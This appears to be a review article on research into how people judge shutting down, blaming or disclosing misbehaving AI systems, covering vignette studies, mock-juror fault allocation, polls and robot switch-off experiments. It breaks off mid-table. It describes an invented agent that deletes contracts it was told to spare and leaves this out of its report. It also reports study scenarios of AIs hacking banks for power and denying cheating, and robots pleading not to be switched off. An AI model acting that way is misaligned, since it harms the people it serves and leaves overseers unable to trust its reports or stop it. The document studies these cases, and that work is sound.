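# How people judge shutting down or disclosing the misbehaviour of autonomous AI systems

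## What are people asked to judge, and how is the judgement measured?

An autonomous system is an AI program or robot that chooses and carries out steps without a person approving each one. Such systems write and run software, sort correspondence, clean floors and drive cars. Sometimes they misbehave, meaning that they break their instructions or accepted norms, whether or not they have intentions. Someone then has to decide whether to stop the system and whom to tell. Psychologists and researchers in human–computer interaction have studied how people make these decisions, but mostly indirectly, by using robots that break down or object, asking who is to blame for a harm, or polling people about AI as a whole.

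An invented case helps separate the questions. A firm asks an AI agent (a program built on a language model that can use tools such as a file system) to clear space on a shared drive, and the office manager tells it to leave the client contracts alone. Overnight the agent deletes forty contracts. The next morning it posts a summary that lists every folder it cleaned except the one that held the contracts. A week later a client asks for a contract, and the manager discovers that it is missing.

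People who hear this story can make four judgements: whether the deletion and the omission were wrong, who is to blame (the agent, the manager, the firm or the company that built the agent), whether the firm should stop the agent, and who should be told what happened. Their reasons for each judgement may be practical, based on danger, usefulness, cost or lost information, or emotional, based on their own pity, guilt, attachment, fear or anger.

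A reader's answer to one question need not predict their answers to the others. They may find the conduct plainly wrong, blame the manager for granting access to the folder, want to keep the agent running because it can help restore the files, and still insist that the clients be told. Similarly, in the interviews for *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants who found an AI's conduct bad also faulted the person dealing with it, and many asked why that person had not shut it down and turned to another AI. Others blamed the programmer.

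Researchers therefore collect separate ratings, but rarely for all four judgements. In *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022), participants rated how wrong, harmful and intentional an action was. In the first experiment of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user asks an AI to make money and it hacks bank accounts to do so. Participants rated the AI and the user on causation, blame, foreseeability and what would have happened otherwise. The scenario is similar to the one with the office agent, but none of the ratings is about switching the AI off or telling the people who lost money, and a high blame score can't be used as a substitute for either.

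### Forms of shutdown and disclosure

"Shutdown" covers several acts, which differ in what they destroy and in whether anyone can reverse them.

| Form | What happens | What it destroys | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | The system stops acting but keeps its place in the task | Nothing except time | Yes, by resuming |
| Switch-off | The program or machine stops running | Unsaved work in progress | Yes, by restarting |
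| Reset | The system restarts in its original state | Its memory of past tasks and users | Only from a backup of that memory |
| Deletion | The operator permanently erases the system | Everything particular to it | No, unless a copy exists elsewhere |

Software complicates this because the office agent may be one of many running copies of the same model, so deleting it would erase its notes and settings but leave the model untouched. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how institutions halt dangerous machines, Perez (2026) argues against treating a stop as one decisive act that switches a machine off. For AI agents, he distinguishes hard stops, which revoke a system's identity and authorisations, from soft stops, which remove its permissions or its access to tools, and adds a further kind that works through the computing hardware. After a soft stop, the office agent would still be running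 but could no longer delete anything. A company can also withdraw a model from its users without destroying it, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 after a US export-control directive. It restored access in stages until 1 July.

Experimenters do not always distinguish between forms of shutdown. In *When a feature becomes a bug*, Hromatko, Tonković and colleagues (2026) described a factory reset that would erase a home robot's memories, then asked participants whether they would "deactivate" the robot. Someone who refuses may object to erasing the memories but not to stopping the robot.

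Disclosure means telling people outside the operator what the system did. A report from the office manager to her director does not count, and neither does a label stating that AI drafted a letter. Disclosures differ in audience and content. The clients whose contracts were deleted can use the news to protect themselves. A regulator can look for the same fault at other firms, possibly without naming this one. Publication makes the information available to everyone, including competitors and future customers, and cannot be undone. The firm might admit that it lost the contracts but leave out that an AI deleted them, or admit the deletion but leave out the misleading summary.

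Shutdown and disclosure also affect each other. If the firm resets the agent before anyone copies its logs, it may erase evidence a regulator would need. An operator also cannot disclose misbehaviour it has not noticed. In July 2026, Hugging Face stopped an intrusion before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents.

### What makes a machine seem human

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human traits such as feelings, intentions or consciousness to something that is not human. *On seeing human* (2007), a widely used theoretical paper, attributes variation in anthropomorphism to how readily knowledge about people comes to mind, how much the observer wants to explain what the thing is doing, and how much the observer wants company. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, add a distinction that matters for interpreting experiments, between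 the human-like cues a designer supplies, such as a robot's face and first name, and whether anybody then attributes a mind to the robot.

Studies trace anthropomorphism to four sources, the first of which is the person judging. People differ in their general tendency to anthropomorphise, which is usually measured with the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire. In the version described in *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour*, respondents rate 15 items about machines, animals and natural things from 0 to 10, such as how far the average robot has consciousness. Another 15 items about plain features, such as durability, serve as a control. *Who Sees Human?*, the paper that introduced the questionnaire, reports that these differences between people are stable and predict how much moral concern and responsibility a person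 gives to a non-human agent. Someone who anthropomorphises more may therefore be both more reluctant to harm a machine that has misbehaved and more willing to blame it. Circumstances also affect anthropomorphism. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites experiments in which people who had just been told that they would probably end up alone ascribed more mind to AI agents.

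A machine's appearance and behaviour can also lead people to see it as human-like, and researchers struggle to separate the two effects. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) compared the explanations that people expected from household robots of three different appearances. Anthropomorphic explanations were more common for robots that looked more human, but they still made up about two thirds of the explanations for the least human-like robot. The paper suggests that this was largely because the robot was described as working on its own and explaining itself.

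Evidence is mixed on whether the words used to describe a machine change how people judge it. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave US participants seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, in either anthropomorphic or non-anthropomorphic wording. Among the 815 people whose answers they kept, the wording made little or no difference to views on responsibility, loss of control or safety testing. The method could detect a change, since a packet of articles warning of catastrophe did shift opinions. Zhang and colleagues changed only a few words in a short character sketch, but those words directly stated what the machine could do or feel. When the sketch gave the machine greater capacities to plan and act, participants judged it more as they judged a human. Plausibly, direct claims about a machine's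 capacities affect judgements more than figures of speech do, although the two studies also measured different things.

### Agency and experience

People can attribute some human mental capacities to a machine without attributing all of them. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) showed this with an online survey that much later work about machines builds on. Respondents compared pairs of characters from a set of thirteen, including an infant, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and Kismet, a robot that responded to people with gaze, facial expressions and babble. In each survey, respondents answered one question, such as which character was more capable of feeling pain, for all 78 possible pairs. Gray and colleagues used 2,399 completed surveys to rank the characters on 18 mental capacities, then looked for capacities that rose and fell together across characters.

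The capacities fell into two groups. Perceived experience, the capacity to feel, covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and seven others. Perceived agency, the capacity to plan and act, covered self-control, morality, memory, planning and three others. God scored high on agency and low on experience. Kismet scored between a chimpanzee and a five-year-old girl on agency, and about the same as the dead woman on experience.

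The two dimensions also correlated with different moral judgements. When respondents chose which of two characters deserved more punishment for causing a death, their choices correlated strongly with agency (0.82, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) and weakly with experience (0.22). When they chose which character it would be more painful to harm, the correlations were 0.85 for experience and 0.26 for agency. Another question described something similar to permanent deletion. According to the survey materials of Gray and colleagues, respondents imagined an event that would destroy all traces of both characters and chose one to save. Those choices correlated with both dimensions.

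On this account, someone who sees the office agent as a capable planner without feelings would readily blame it and feel no distress at erasing it. The survey cannot establish this, because its correlations are across thirteen characters, only one of them a machine. They show how people judge a robot differently from a child or a frog, but not whether a person who sees more agency in a given robot will want to punish it more. The respondents were also volunteers who had followed links from psychology websites.

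*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) applied the measure to systems closer to today's. 975 US participants rated 14 AIs and 12 other entities from 0 to 100 on two questions per dimension, covering planning and self-control for agency, and pain and pleasure for experience. The AIs averaged between 22 and 39 on agency, where an adult human scored 94, and between 5 and 17 on experience. AgentGPT, a program that splits a goal into subtasks and the entity on the list most like the office agent, scored about the same as a chicken on agency and a rock on experience. The 2007 division between the dimensions was somewhat less clear among the AIs, since perceived experience predicted how much moral responsibility people assigned to a system about as strongly as perceived agency did.

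These four questions are becoming a standard instrument. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, reuses them almost word for word, but its participants were told to forget the AI systems in the scenarios and rate the ones they use in daily life. These scores reflect jurors' general views of AI and give little evidence of how they saw the system in the case.

### Vignettes, encounters and polls

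Most of the evidence comes from vignette experiments, in which participants read randomly assigned versions of a short story and judge it. In a typical one, by Hromatko and colleagues, 519 participants read that the manufacturer of their home robot had found a defect that might be trivial or might endanger the household. The manufacturer wanted them to reset the robot, but the robot begged them not to. Each participant saw one of six faces, chosen at random, which was either male or female and looked human, robotic or ambiguous. Random assignment spreads differences between people, such as caution or enthusiasm about robots, roughly evenly across the six groups, so a clear difference between the groups' answers can be attributed to the faces.

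Hromatko and colleagues found that people with a stronger tendency to anthropomorphise were less willing to deactivate the robot. Because researchers cannot randomly assign personality traits, this finding is an association, and some other trait that goes along with the tendency could explain it.

Participants used a scale from 0 to 10 to rate whether they would deactivate the robot, where 0 meant definitely not, 5 meant unsure and 10 meant certainly. An average near 5 is ambiguous because participants may have been mostly unsure or split between the two ends of the scale. Scores are also hard to compare between studies with different questions and scale endpoints.

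Variance measures how much the answers in a group differ, and an effect size can state what share of it goes with a given factor. In this experiment, anthropomorphic tendency accounted for 4.0% of the variance in willingness to deactivate, after setting aside what the other factors explained. An effect of that size means that a participant who scored three points higher on the ten-point questionnaire was about one point less willing to deactivate, and that nearly all the disagreement between participants had other causes. The robot's appearance accounted for 0.6%, too little to distinguish from chance. Other studies of anthropomorphic tendency find effects of similar size. For example, in *“Cute Companion” or “Awful Thing”* it accounted for 6.2% of the variance in how alive robots seemed.

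The weakness of vignettes is that the choice is hypothetical. The participants in Zagreb owned no such robot, risked nothing by keeping it, and saw a still picture of a face. Their robot had also done nothing wrong, so the case differs from that of an agent that deletes files and omits the deletions from its report.

In laboratory studies, participants encounter a machine instead of reading a story. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, had people do a short task while a robotic arm appeared interested in what they were doing, and then asked them to turn the arm off. Switch-off experiments are attractive because researchers can observe what people do as well as what they say. But participants have a strong reason to follow an experimenter's instruction, so turning the arm off is weak evidence that they thought it should be off. The arm, like the home robot, also had not misbehaved.

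Encounters are also expensive to run, so samples tend to be small and made up of students. Ladak and colleagues mention an earlier study of how people perceive AIs that used 36 US undergraduates and other university students. By the usual calculation, a comparison of two groups needs roughly 190 people in total to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that accounts for 4% of the variance. With 36 people, the effect would have to account for nearly a fifth of the variance to have the same chance of being detected. A small experiment that finds no difference can therefore rule out only large differences.

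A good opinion poll can estimate how common a view is because its sample resembles the population. Ladak and colleagues cite a nationally representative US survey in which 10% of people believed that ChatGPT was sentient. The usual weakness of polls is that they ask about "AI" in general, so each respondent has to decide which system to picture, and people judge systems differently. On the 0 to 100 scale that Ladak and colleagues used for moral agency, the capacity to do right or wrong, a robot vacuum cleaner averaged 23 and a Tesla with self-driving software averaged 55. Hou and colleagues included a general statement that people may become unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. Someone who agrees with it is expressing a worry about future systems, and may still think that a firm should only pause an agent that deleted its contracts.

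## When an AI does harm, whom do people blame and what do they want done to it?

People's idea of wrongdoing by an AI is wider than breaking instructions. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* reports interviews with 28 people whom it treats as non-experts, among them a nurse, a web developer and several students. When the interviewer asked for their general opinion of language models, half mentioned some bad behaviour, such as inaccurate answers or the loss of jobs. When she asked directly how these systems can be bad, all but two gave an example. The examples included offences against the truth, such as invented facts and bias, and offences against people, such as spying on them, injuring them, helping criminals or escaping human direction.

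The interviewer then showed each participant seven mock conversations in which an AI violated a moral norm.

| What the AI did | Participants who called it bad (of 28) |
|---|---|
| Gave illogical advice on structuring a paper and insisted on it | 25 |
| Locked a worker out of everything except work for 48 hours | 21 |
| Won a coin-toss game three times running and denied cheating | 20 |
| Sent a military analysis over the head of the commander who had asked for it | 20 |
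| Told someone who had had a bad day that they might be a flop | 16 |
| Invented attractions for a holiday in Hawaii | 15 |
| Revealed that it had used a person's chats to improve its own performance and profits | 6 |

This order has little to do with danger. More people condemned useless writing advice than condemned an AI that bypassed a military commander, and five participants were torn about the military case because the AI might have been protecting people. In nearly every scenario, participants complained that the AI had not done its job and that it had been rude, pushy or insincere. People who read about the office agent that deleted forty contracts might therefore object to its incompetence as much as to its misleading summary.

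The participants who asked why the user had not shut the AI down meant that the user could have stopped using it. One said they "would have actually gone to another model", and another said the user could always walk away. Leaving a chatbot stops it only for that user and destroys nothing. A customer can leave for the practical reason that another product will do the job better, but the office manager's firm has to decide whether the agent keeps working for everybody. The sample was small and leaned liberal, and the AI's conduct was in plain view in most of the conversations, so the interviews provide little evidence about how people judge an AI that leaves its own misbehaviour out of a report.

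### Who chose to hack the bank?

The experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* show how blame shifts when the user or the AI makes different choices. In the bank-hacking story, a user named Henry Brown asks the AI only to "generate money quickly", and the AI chooses the crime on its own.

Fifty people read this version in Study 1. They rated Brown and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100, so they could blame one without excusing the other. The AI scored 78.4 for blame and Brown 45. Participants also rated the AI higher than Brown as a cause of the losses (80.4 against 42.2) and on its ability to foresee them (67.9 against 38.1). Of the explanations they gave for their ratings, 26% mentioned intention or foresight, 20% the AI's autonomy and 18% a broken norm.

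Study 2 compared three versions of the story, each read by just over 50 people. In the first, Brown tells the AI to hack the bank, and readers blamed him more than the AI (86.7 against 47.4). In the second, he asks only for money, and readers blamed the AI more, as in the original result (73.7 against 49.7 for Brown). In the third, Brown tells the AI only that he has political ambitions and wants funds for a campaign. The AI concludes that money would increase its own influence and hacks the bank for that reason. Blame was almost the same as in the second version, at 73.2 for the AI and 49.4 for Brown.

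The AI draws most of the blame once it chooses the criminal method, and choosing the goal as well adds no measurable blame. This is a little surprising, because an AI that seeks power for itself sounds far more alarming than one that takes a vague request too far. But the scales measured blame and causation, not alarm. Whether the AI chose its own goal might still matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to pause or delete it.

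Two things make the numbers less certain. The version in which Brown orders the hack also calls him "a malicious user", which probably raised his score somewhat. Brown also scored almost 50 even when he had only talked about his plans, so some participants may have used the middle of the scale to express doubt.

Study 3 reversed the roles, so that an AI instructed a human. Together with Study 2, this let the researchers compare how much people blamed a human and an AI for the same act.

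| The act | Average blame if an AI did it | Average blame if a human did it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the other to hack the bank | 57 | 87 |
| Hacked the bank on the other's orders | 47 | 87 |
| Was asked only for money and chose to hack the bank | 74 | 94 |
| Asked the other only for money | 26 | 50 |

In every row the human receives more blame. The score in Study 1 was therefore high because the AI had done the worse thing, not because people judge machines more harshly than humans. The researchers suggest that people see an AI under orders as having little freedom to refuse, whereas a human could have refused a criminal order. The earlier experiments they review had mixed results. A robot drew less blame than a human or a company that made the same farming decision, but in studies of self-driving vehicles people blamed the systems more than the humans.

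Study 5 described the AI agent as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When Brown had asked only for money, participants rated the tool's blame at 79, the model's at 70 and Brown's at 28. Brown had received about 50 when the AI was presented as a single system, so describing it as two parts considerably reduced the blame on its user. The study leaves open whether someone who blames the part with access to the accounts would be content to revoke that access and leave the language model running.

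Participants' estimates of how likely the losses would have been without each party suggest a possible reason for stopping the AI. In Study 1, they put the likelihood at 16 out of 100 without the AI and 38 without Brown, so someone who wanted only to prevent such losses would remove the AI first. When Brown had ordered the hack, however, the two estimates did not differ reliably, so removing either would have seemed about equally useful.

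### Dividing the fault and paying for the damage

When people rate each party's blame on a separate scale, they can blame everyone. A court that apportions fault has to make the shares add up to 100%, and under current US law it can't assign any share to the AI, which is not a legal person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in the mock-juror study mentioned earlier, examined how people assign blame when they have to follow this rule. Their 199 US participants each judged two of four cases: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. All four cases involved carelessness, not deliberate harm.

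At first, participants could divide the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. Among the 190 who passed the comprehension checks on both cases, 36% gave the AI some of the fault at least once. They did so in nearly 40% of answers about the manuscript and data-loss cases, compared with 16% for the kidnapping case and 10% for the diet case. How much mind participants saw in everyday AI systems made little difference.

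In the data-loss case, which resembles the story of the office agent, an AI deletes important files without checking with anyone. The man who loses them had managed the shared server and ignored two emails recommending backups and labels. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault because it had not checked first, and saw no reason to blame the company behind it separately. Another gave the AI 35% but connected its conduct to the people who had configured it, saying that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it to.

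Nguyen and colleagues then told participants that the AI could not bear fault and asked them to divide the full 100% again. Three of these jurors had first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the deploying company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. If a company answers for its AI as an employer answers for an employee, it should take on the AI's 15%, for a total of 55%. One of the three jurors divided the fault this way. Another spread the AI's 15% across the other parties in proportion to their existing shares, which brought the company to 47%. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and cut the company's to 30%.

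Measured against the employer rule, people shifted some of the AI's blame to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 answers that blamed an AI (73%). This is a demanding standard, because a juror who merely rescales the remaining shares fails it. When Nguyen and colleagues counted only the answers in which the company ended up with less than its proportional share, the figure fell to 27%. How often people excuse the company therefore depends on which benchmark seems fair.

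The shares of fault determine who pays for the loss. Under the rule that simply reduces damages by the victim's share, a victim with a loss of $100,000 and 10% of the fault can recover $90,000. The juror who raised the victim's share to 25% would have cut that to $75,000. In the data-loss case, participants assigned the victim 41% of the fault on average when they could not assign any to the AI.

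Under some legal rules, a small change in fault can greatly change how much is paid. Under contributory negligence, a victim with any fault at all recovers nothing. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full damages owed from any defendant who is partly at fault, even if the other defendant has no money. In the last stage, participants learned either one of these rules or a rule without a sudden cut-off, and a calculator showed them what their percentages meant in dollars. Only 10 of 258 answers under a rule with a cut-off moved across it, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. The pooled analysis found a shift of 3.9 percentage points towards outcomes that favour victims, with an uncertainty range of 0.3 to 7.6. Participants seem to have assigned fault largely without working back from the payment they wanted, so it is risky to infer from a high blame score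 that a person wants the blamed party to pay.

### What would it mean to punish software?

In *Till I can get my satisfaction*, Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) reviewed the research on punishing AI and found very little that measures what the public wants. They regard a study by Lima and colleagues (2021) as the first serious attempt. Its participants considered AI systems moderately responsible for serious harms in settings such as medicine and war, and said they wanted to punish the systems. But they were mostly unwilling to let an AI own assets or have legal independence, which Lima and colleagues considered preconditions for punishment.

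The participants also doubted that punishment would succeed as retribution or deter the AI from repeating its mistake. They did think that it could help to reform the system, much as corrective feedback trains a model. These answers are hard to reconcile, because reform is also supposed to prevent a repeat. Perhaps participants doubted that an AI can fear a penalty but accepted that engineers can correct its behaviour.

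The options for punishing software include deletion, retraining and restriction. The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy has proposed deletion as the equivalent of the death penalty, and work for the public good as the equivalent of community service. Critics called these proposals poorly thought out. Retraining has a precedent in experiments where people punished a machine by taking away points or draining its power. Restriction would mean removing a system's permissions or moving it to other work. Ungless and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether the public would count any of these as punishment. They suggest that destroying a car feels more like a penalty than deleting one copy of a program. If the firm deletes the office agent while the same model keeps running in a thousand other offices, it is hard to say who has been punished for the contracts.

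People can act in anger in ways they don't endorse on reflection. In an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra (2004), a computer program split a shared sum of money unfairly, and participants gave up part of their own reward so that the computer would get less. Later they acknowledged that money means nothing to a computer. After a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, some residents attacked other self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with her death. Both cases suggest that people may want to hurt a machine out of emotion, but they don't show how common this is. The attackers in Arizona may also have been angry with the companies, or about the testing of such cars on their streets.

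Some scholars take victims' emotional satisfaction seriously as a purpose of punishment. The legal scholar Christina Mulligan argues that victims cannot simply decide to get satisfaction from something other than the apparent cause of their suffering, so a fine for the developer may leave them dissatisfied. The philosopher Trystan Goetze takes the opposing view that blaming something that cannot respond to moral reasons is "merely shouting into the void". Ungless and colleagues side with Mulligan because they think catharsis has some value and developers learn from public condemnation what standards they have to meet. They offer this as a reason for research. There are no data yet on whether victims feel better after an operator deletes an AI.

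### Stopping an AI to punish it, or to prevent more harm

A firm may delete an AI as retribution for what it did or to stop it from doing it again. A questionnaire that records only the deletion can't be used to identify the motive. According to Ungless and colleagues, Waytz and colleagues combined several questions into one measure of blame after an accident with a self-driving vehicle. The questions included whether the engineer should be "punished", whether the company should be "punished financially" and, as the equivalent for the vehicle, whether it should be "destroyed". Participants who agreed that the vehicle should be destroyed may have wanted revenge, or may have wanted to keep a dangerous car off the road.

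Changing the facts of the office story would separate the wish to punish the agent from the wish to prevent further harm. Suppose the engineers find the fault within an hour, correct it and demonstrate convincingly that it cannot recur. A shutdown is then no longer needed for prevention, so a reader who still wants the agent deleted either wants to punish it or does not trust the repair. Suppose instead that an outsider tricked the agent into deleting the contracts by hiding an instruction in a document. Many readers would blame the outsider, but they would still have good reason to stop the agent, because it remains dangerous until somebody fixes the vulnerability.

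The motives also favour different forms of shutdown. Prevention only requires removing the danger, so pausing the agent or withdrawing its right to delete files may be enough, but the measure has to reach every copy with the same fault. Permanently deleting only the agent that lost the contracts goes further than prevention requires and leaves any faulty copies running, although it might satisfy somebody who wants that particular agent punished. Retraining is harder to classify because it corrects the system and can also feel like a penalty. If Lima and colleagues' participants meant correction when they endorsed the reforming role of punishment, part of the apparent wish to punish AI is a wish to have it repaired.

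In the interviews about bad behaviour, the suggestions to walk away or use another model were preventive or just practical, while the spiteful behaviour towards the unfair computer was punitive. None of these studies asked people to choose between pausing, repairing and deleting an AI that had misbehaved and to explain their choice, so how much each motive matters in such a case is unknown.

### Does blaming the machine excuse its makers?

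One political objection to punishing AI at all is that if the public directs its anger at a program, the company that built or deployed it can delete the program, announce that it has dealt with the culprit and carry on as before. Bryson and colleagues, writing about legal personhood for machines, warned that corporations could assign their responsibility to an AI whose punishment would achieve nothing. Others call this "agency laundering". Air Canada tried something like this when its chatbot misled a customer, but a tribunal ruled that the company was as responsible for the chatbot's answers as for the rest of its website.

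The objection depends on the assumption that people who blame the machine blame its makers less. Study 4 of the bank-hacking experiments bears on this because it added the AI's developer to the story. In the version where Brown orders the hack, the developer's own tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, and the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version where Brown asks only for money, the developer had skipped the tests. Participants considered the developer a major cause of the losses in both versions, and judged ignoring the results about as severely as never testing. Adding the developer left ratings of the AI largely unchanged but lowered Brown's, most clearly when he had asked only for money.

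These results count against the idea that people have a fixed amount of blame and will put it all on the machine. They are weaker evidence than they may appear, though, because both versions stated something the developer had done wrong, which is seldom so clear when an incident first becomes public. The experiment also tested whether mentioning a developer reduces the blame placed on the AI, while the objection is that a blameworthy AI reduces the blame placed on the developer. Testing that would have required a version with the same developer and a less blameworthy machine.

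People may be more lenient with those who hand a task to a machine. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) tested this with real money and 149 participants at a German university. Each participant solved ten visual puzzles, then chose whether a stranger's payment would depend on their own answers or a substitute's. The substitute was another participant for some and an algorithm with the same error rate for others. The stranger could then raise or lower the decision-maker's earnings by up to €4, setting separate amounts for success and failure.

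When a task failed, people who had relied on the algorithm received about €1.30 on average, significantly more than the €0.85 received by people who had relied on themselves (p = 0.041). People who had relied on another human received only about €0.10 more than those who had relied on themselves, which was not a significant difference. Feier and colleagues conclude that relying on machines may help decision-makers avoid punishment.

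The evidence for that conclusion is weak. One result was significant and the other was not, but that does not establish that they differ. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the gap between them, about €0.35, could easily be due to chance. On average, strangers gave money even after a failure, so "less punishment" here means a slightly larger gift. The decision-makers were users who delegated a puzzle, so they correspond more to the office manager than to the company that built the agent, and their algorithm made errors but did not misbehave.

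The mock-juror results support the objection more strongly because the shares had to add up to 100%, so any fault assigned to an AI reduced someone else's share. When the law removes the AI from the allocation, that share does not always return to the deploying company. Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for careless deployers and users of generative AI, so that a victim could still collect from the company when blame has shifted to a user who cannot pay. They acknowledge that this would not help when blame has shifted to the victim. Some jurors held the creator responsible without such a rule, and one wrote, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden." Earlier work by Lima and colleagues, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, also found that people expected developers to pay more than users for harm that machines cause.

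On this evidence, people can blame an AI and still blame its makers, but blaming the AI can harm victims when a procedure forces a choice between the two. Researchers have not yet measured whether shutting down an AI has the same effect. Deleting a system might make its operator look as though it has admitted fault, or as though it has already made up for the harm. A preventive pause carries less risk of drawing blame away from the makers, because it doesn't assign blame and leaves the records intact for anyone who wants to examine what the makers did.

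### Polls on control and on slowing AI

Two US polls from the autumn of 2026 can be mistaken for evidence about shutdown. One was by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of adults in that poll thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and roughly as many wanted it to protect the country's workforce. Around three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast.

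CBS News and the polling firm YouGov conducted the other survey, of 2,051 adults, on 16–18 September. It asked about stopping AI as well as slowing it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and even more worry that people will use the models to harm others. Yet they would rather slow AI down, and very few want to stop it completely. Most believe the country needs it to compete, and many hope it will lead to medical discoveries.

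In that poll, "stop" refers to the development of a whole technology. A respondent who opposes such a stop can consistently support deleting one faulty agent, and may be keener to do so if it lets the rest of the industry continue. Likewise, someone who wants AI development to slow down may still want the office agent kept running under supervision for another day because it has the information about where the files went.

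It is similarly hard to tell from people's support for human control what they would want done with a misbehaving agent. A firm has control of an agent if it can pause it, limit its permissions or switch it off, and someone who values control may want the firm to have these options without wanting it to use them. The AP-NORC question also gave the task to the government, whereas the operator usually makes the first decision about a misbehaving agent. Neither poll described an incident or the expense or losses a shutdown would cause, and neither offered repair as an alternative.

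## Will people switch off a machine that objects, and what reasons do they give?

A few laboratory experiments have put people beside a machine they could switch off, which is very different from asking them to rate blame or answer a poll. In an early one, *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), the machine begged to stay on. Each participant spent eight minutes playing Mastermind, a game about working out a hidden combination of colours, on the same side as the iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a movable cat's face. Depending on the version, the robot's suggestions were good or poor, and it either asked kindly whether it could make one or insisted that it was its turn.

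The experimenter then told the participant over a walkie-talkie to switch the robot off with a dial. The participant had already been told in writing that this would permanently erase the robot's memory and personality. In every version, the robot immediately began to plead, and its speech slowed as the participant turned the dial.

In a study by Bartneck and colleagues, all 38 participants with usable results switched the robot off. They took 34.5 seconds on average when it had been clever and agreeable, 17.7 when it had been agreeable but made poor suggestions, 15.3 when it had been clever but insistent, and 11.8 when it had been neither clever nor agreeable. The researchers concluded that people hesitate because they see a clever, agreeable robot as partly alive and feel they owe something to a partner that has helped them.

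The evidence for this is thin. Only eight people met the clever and agreeable robot, their times varied widely, and the researchers ask for great care with the results. They timed participants from the instruction until the dial reached "off", which included any time spent listening to the plea. Someone might listen longer to a robot they liked without being any less willing to switch it off.

Accounts also differ on how free the participants were. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* mentions an observing scientist who forced them to turn the robot off. According to the original paper, they were alone with the robot, nobody urged them on, and they could have left it running. They had still received an instruction, which some seem to have taken as a duty. In a report carried by the radio station KAZU (2013), Bartneck recalled participants who told the robot they were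 sorry but really had to do it, and then still held back. His team did not ask participants for their reasons in a form it could count, so the experiment measured how reluctant they were but not why.

### The robot that was scared of the dark

A team in Germany let people choose whether to switch off Nao, a humanoid robot, and asked them to explain their choice. This was the main experiment in Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants ...* The analysis covers 85 people, nearly all of them students, with an average age of 23.

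The researchers told participants that they were testing a new algorithm to improve the robot's interactions. The experimenter pointed out the off button along with several other functions, so that participants would not expect to have to choose whether to switch the robot off. The experimenter then claimed to be going upstairs to check a data transfer and said they would not be able to see or hear anything, but was controlling the robot from another room. Cameras supposedly there to catch the robot's mistakes recorded whether participants pressed the button and how long they waited.

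Each participant spent about ten minutes with the robot. The two planned a week by choosing an activity for each day, and then the robot asked questions such as whether the participant preferred pizza or pasta. With about half the participants, the robot was social. It joked, mentioned its birthday and claimed to have once eaten a pizza as big as itself. With the others, it was functional and only confirmed each answer before moving on.

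A voice over the loudspeakers then announced that the computer had to save the data, which might take some time, and that participants could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot begged 43 of them not to and said it was scared it would not "brighten up again". With the other 42 it stayed silent. The experiment combined two styles of conversation with these two endings, and participants were randomly assigned to one of the four resulting groups.

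Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the objection left the robot on (30%), compared with one of the 42 who did not (2%). This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The style of conversation had no reliable effect on the decision, but it did affect how long people waited before switching the robot off.

| Robot's conversation | Robot's response to the offer | Average wait before trying to switch it off |
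|---|---|---|
| Social | Objected | 6.2 seconds |
| Social | Silent | 5.1 seconds |
| Functional | Objected | 14.4 seconds |
| Functional | Silent | 4.3 seconds |

People waited longest to switch the robot off after the least personal conversations, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The researchers suggest that because the robot had only been confirming answers, its sudden display of fear contradicted people's impression of it, and they needed time to make sense of this. The experiment did not measure that puzzlement directly. The waits in that group also varied enormously, so a few very slow people may have pulled up the average. The table does not include the 14 people who never tried to switch the robot off.

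How long people hesitated is also a poor measure of pity for the robot. People who had chatted with the social robot liked it more, and those who liked it more reported more stress after the decision, but they did not hesitate longer. The robot's objection delayed people who were keen on technology but not those who weren't. Horstmann and colleagues think the enthusiasts may have been curious about what the robot would do next, in which case some of the hesitation came from curiosity rather than pity.

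### Pity, respect and permission

The 14 people who left the robot on explained why in their own words, and Horstmann and colleagues sorted the answers into six categories. The counts add up to 22 because some people gave more than one reason. The last column of the table separates practical from emotional reasons, a distinction the researchers did not use.

| Reason for leaving the robot on | People | Practical or emotional? |
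|---|---|---|
| They felt sorry for it or did not want it to be scared | 8 | Emotional |
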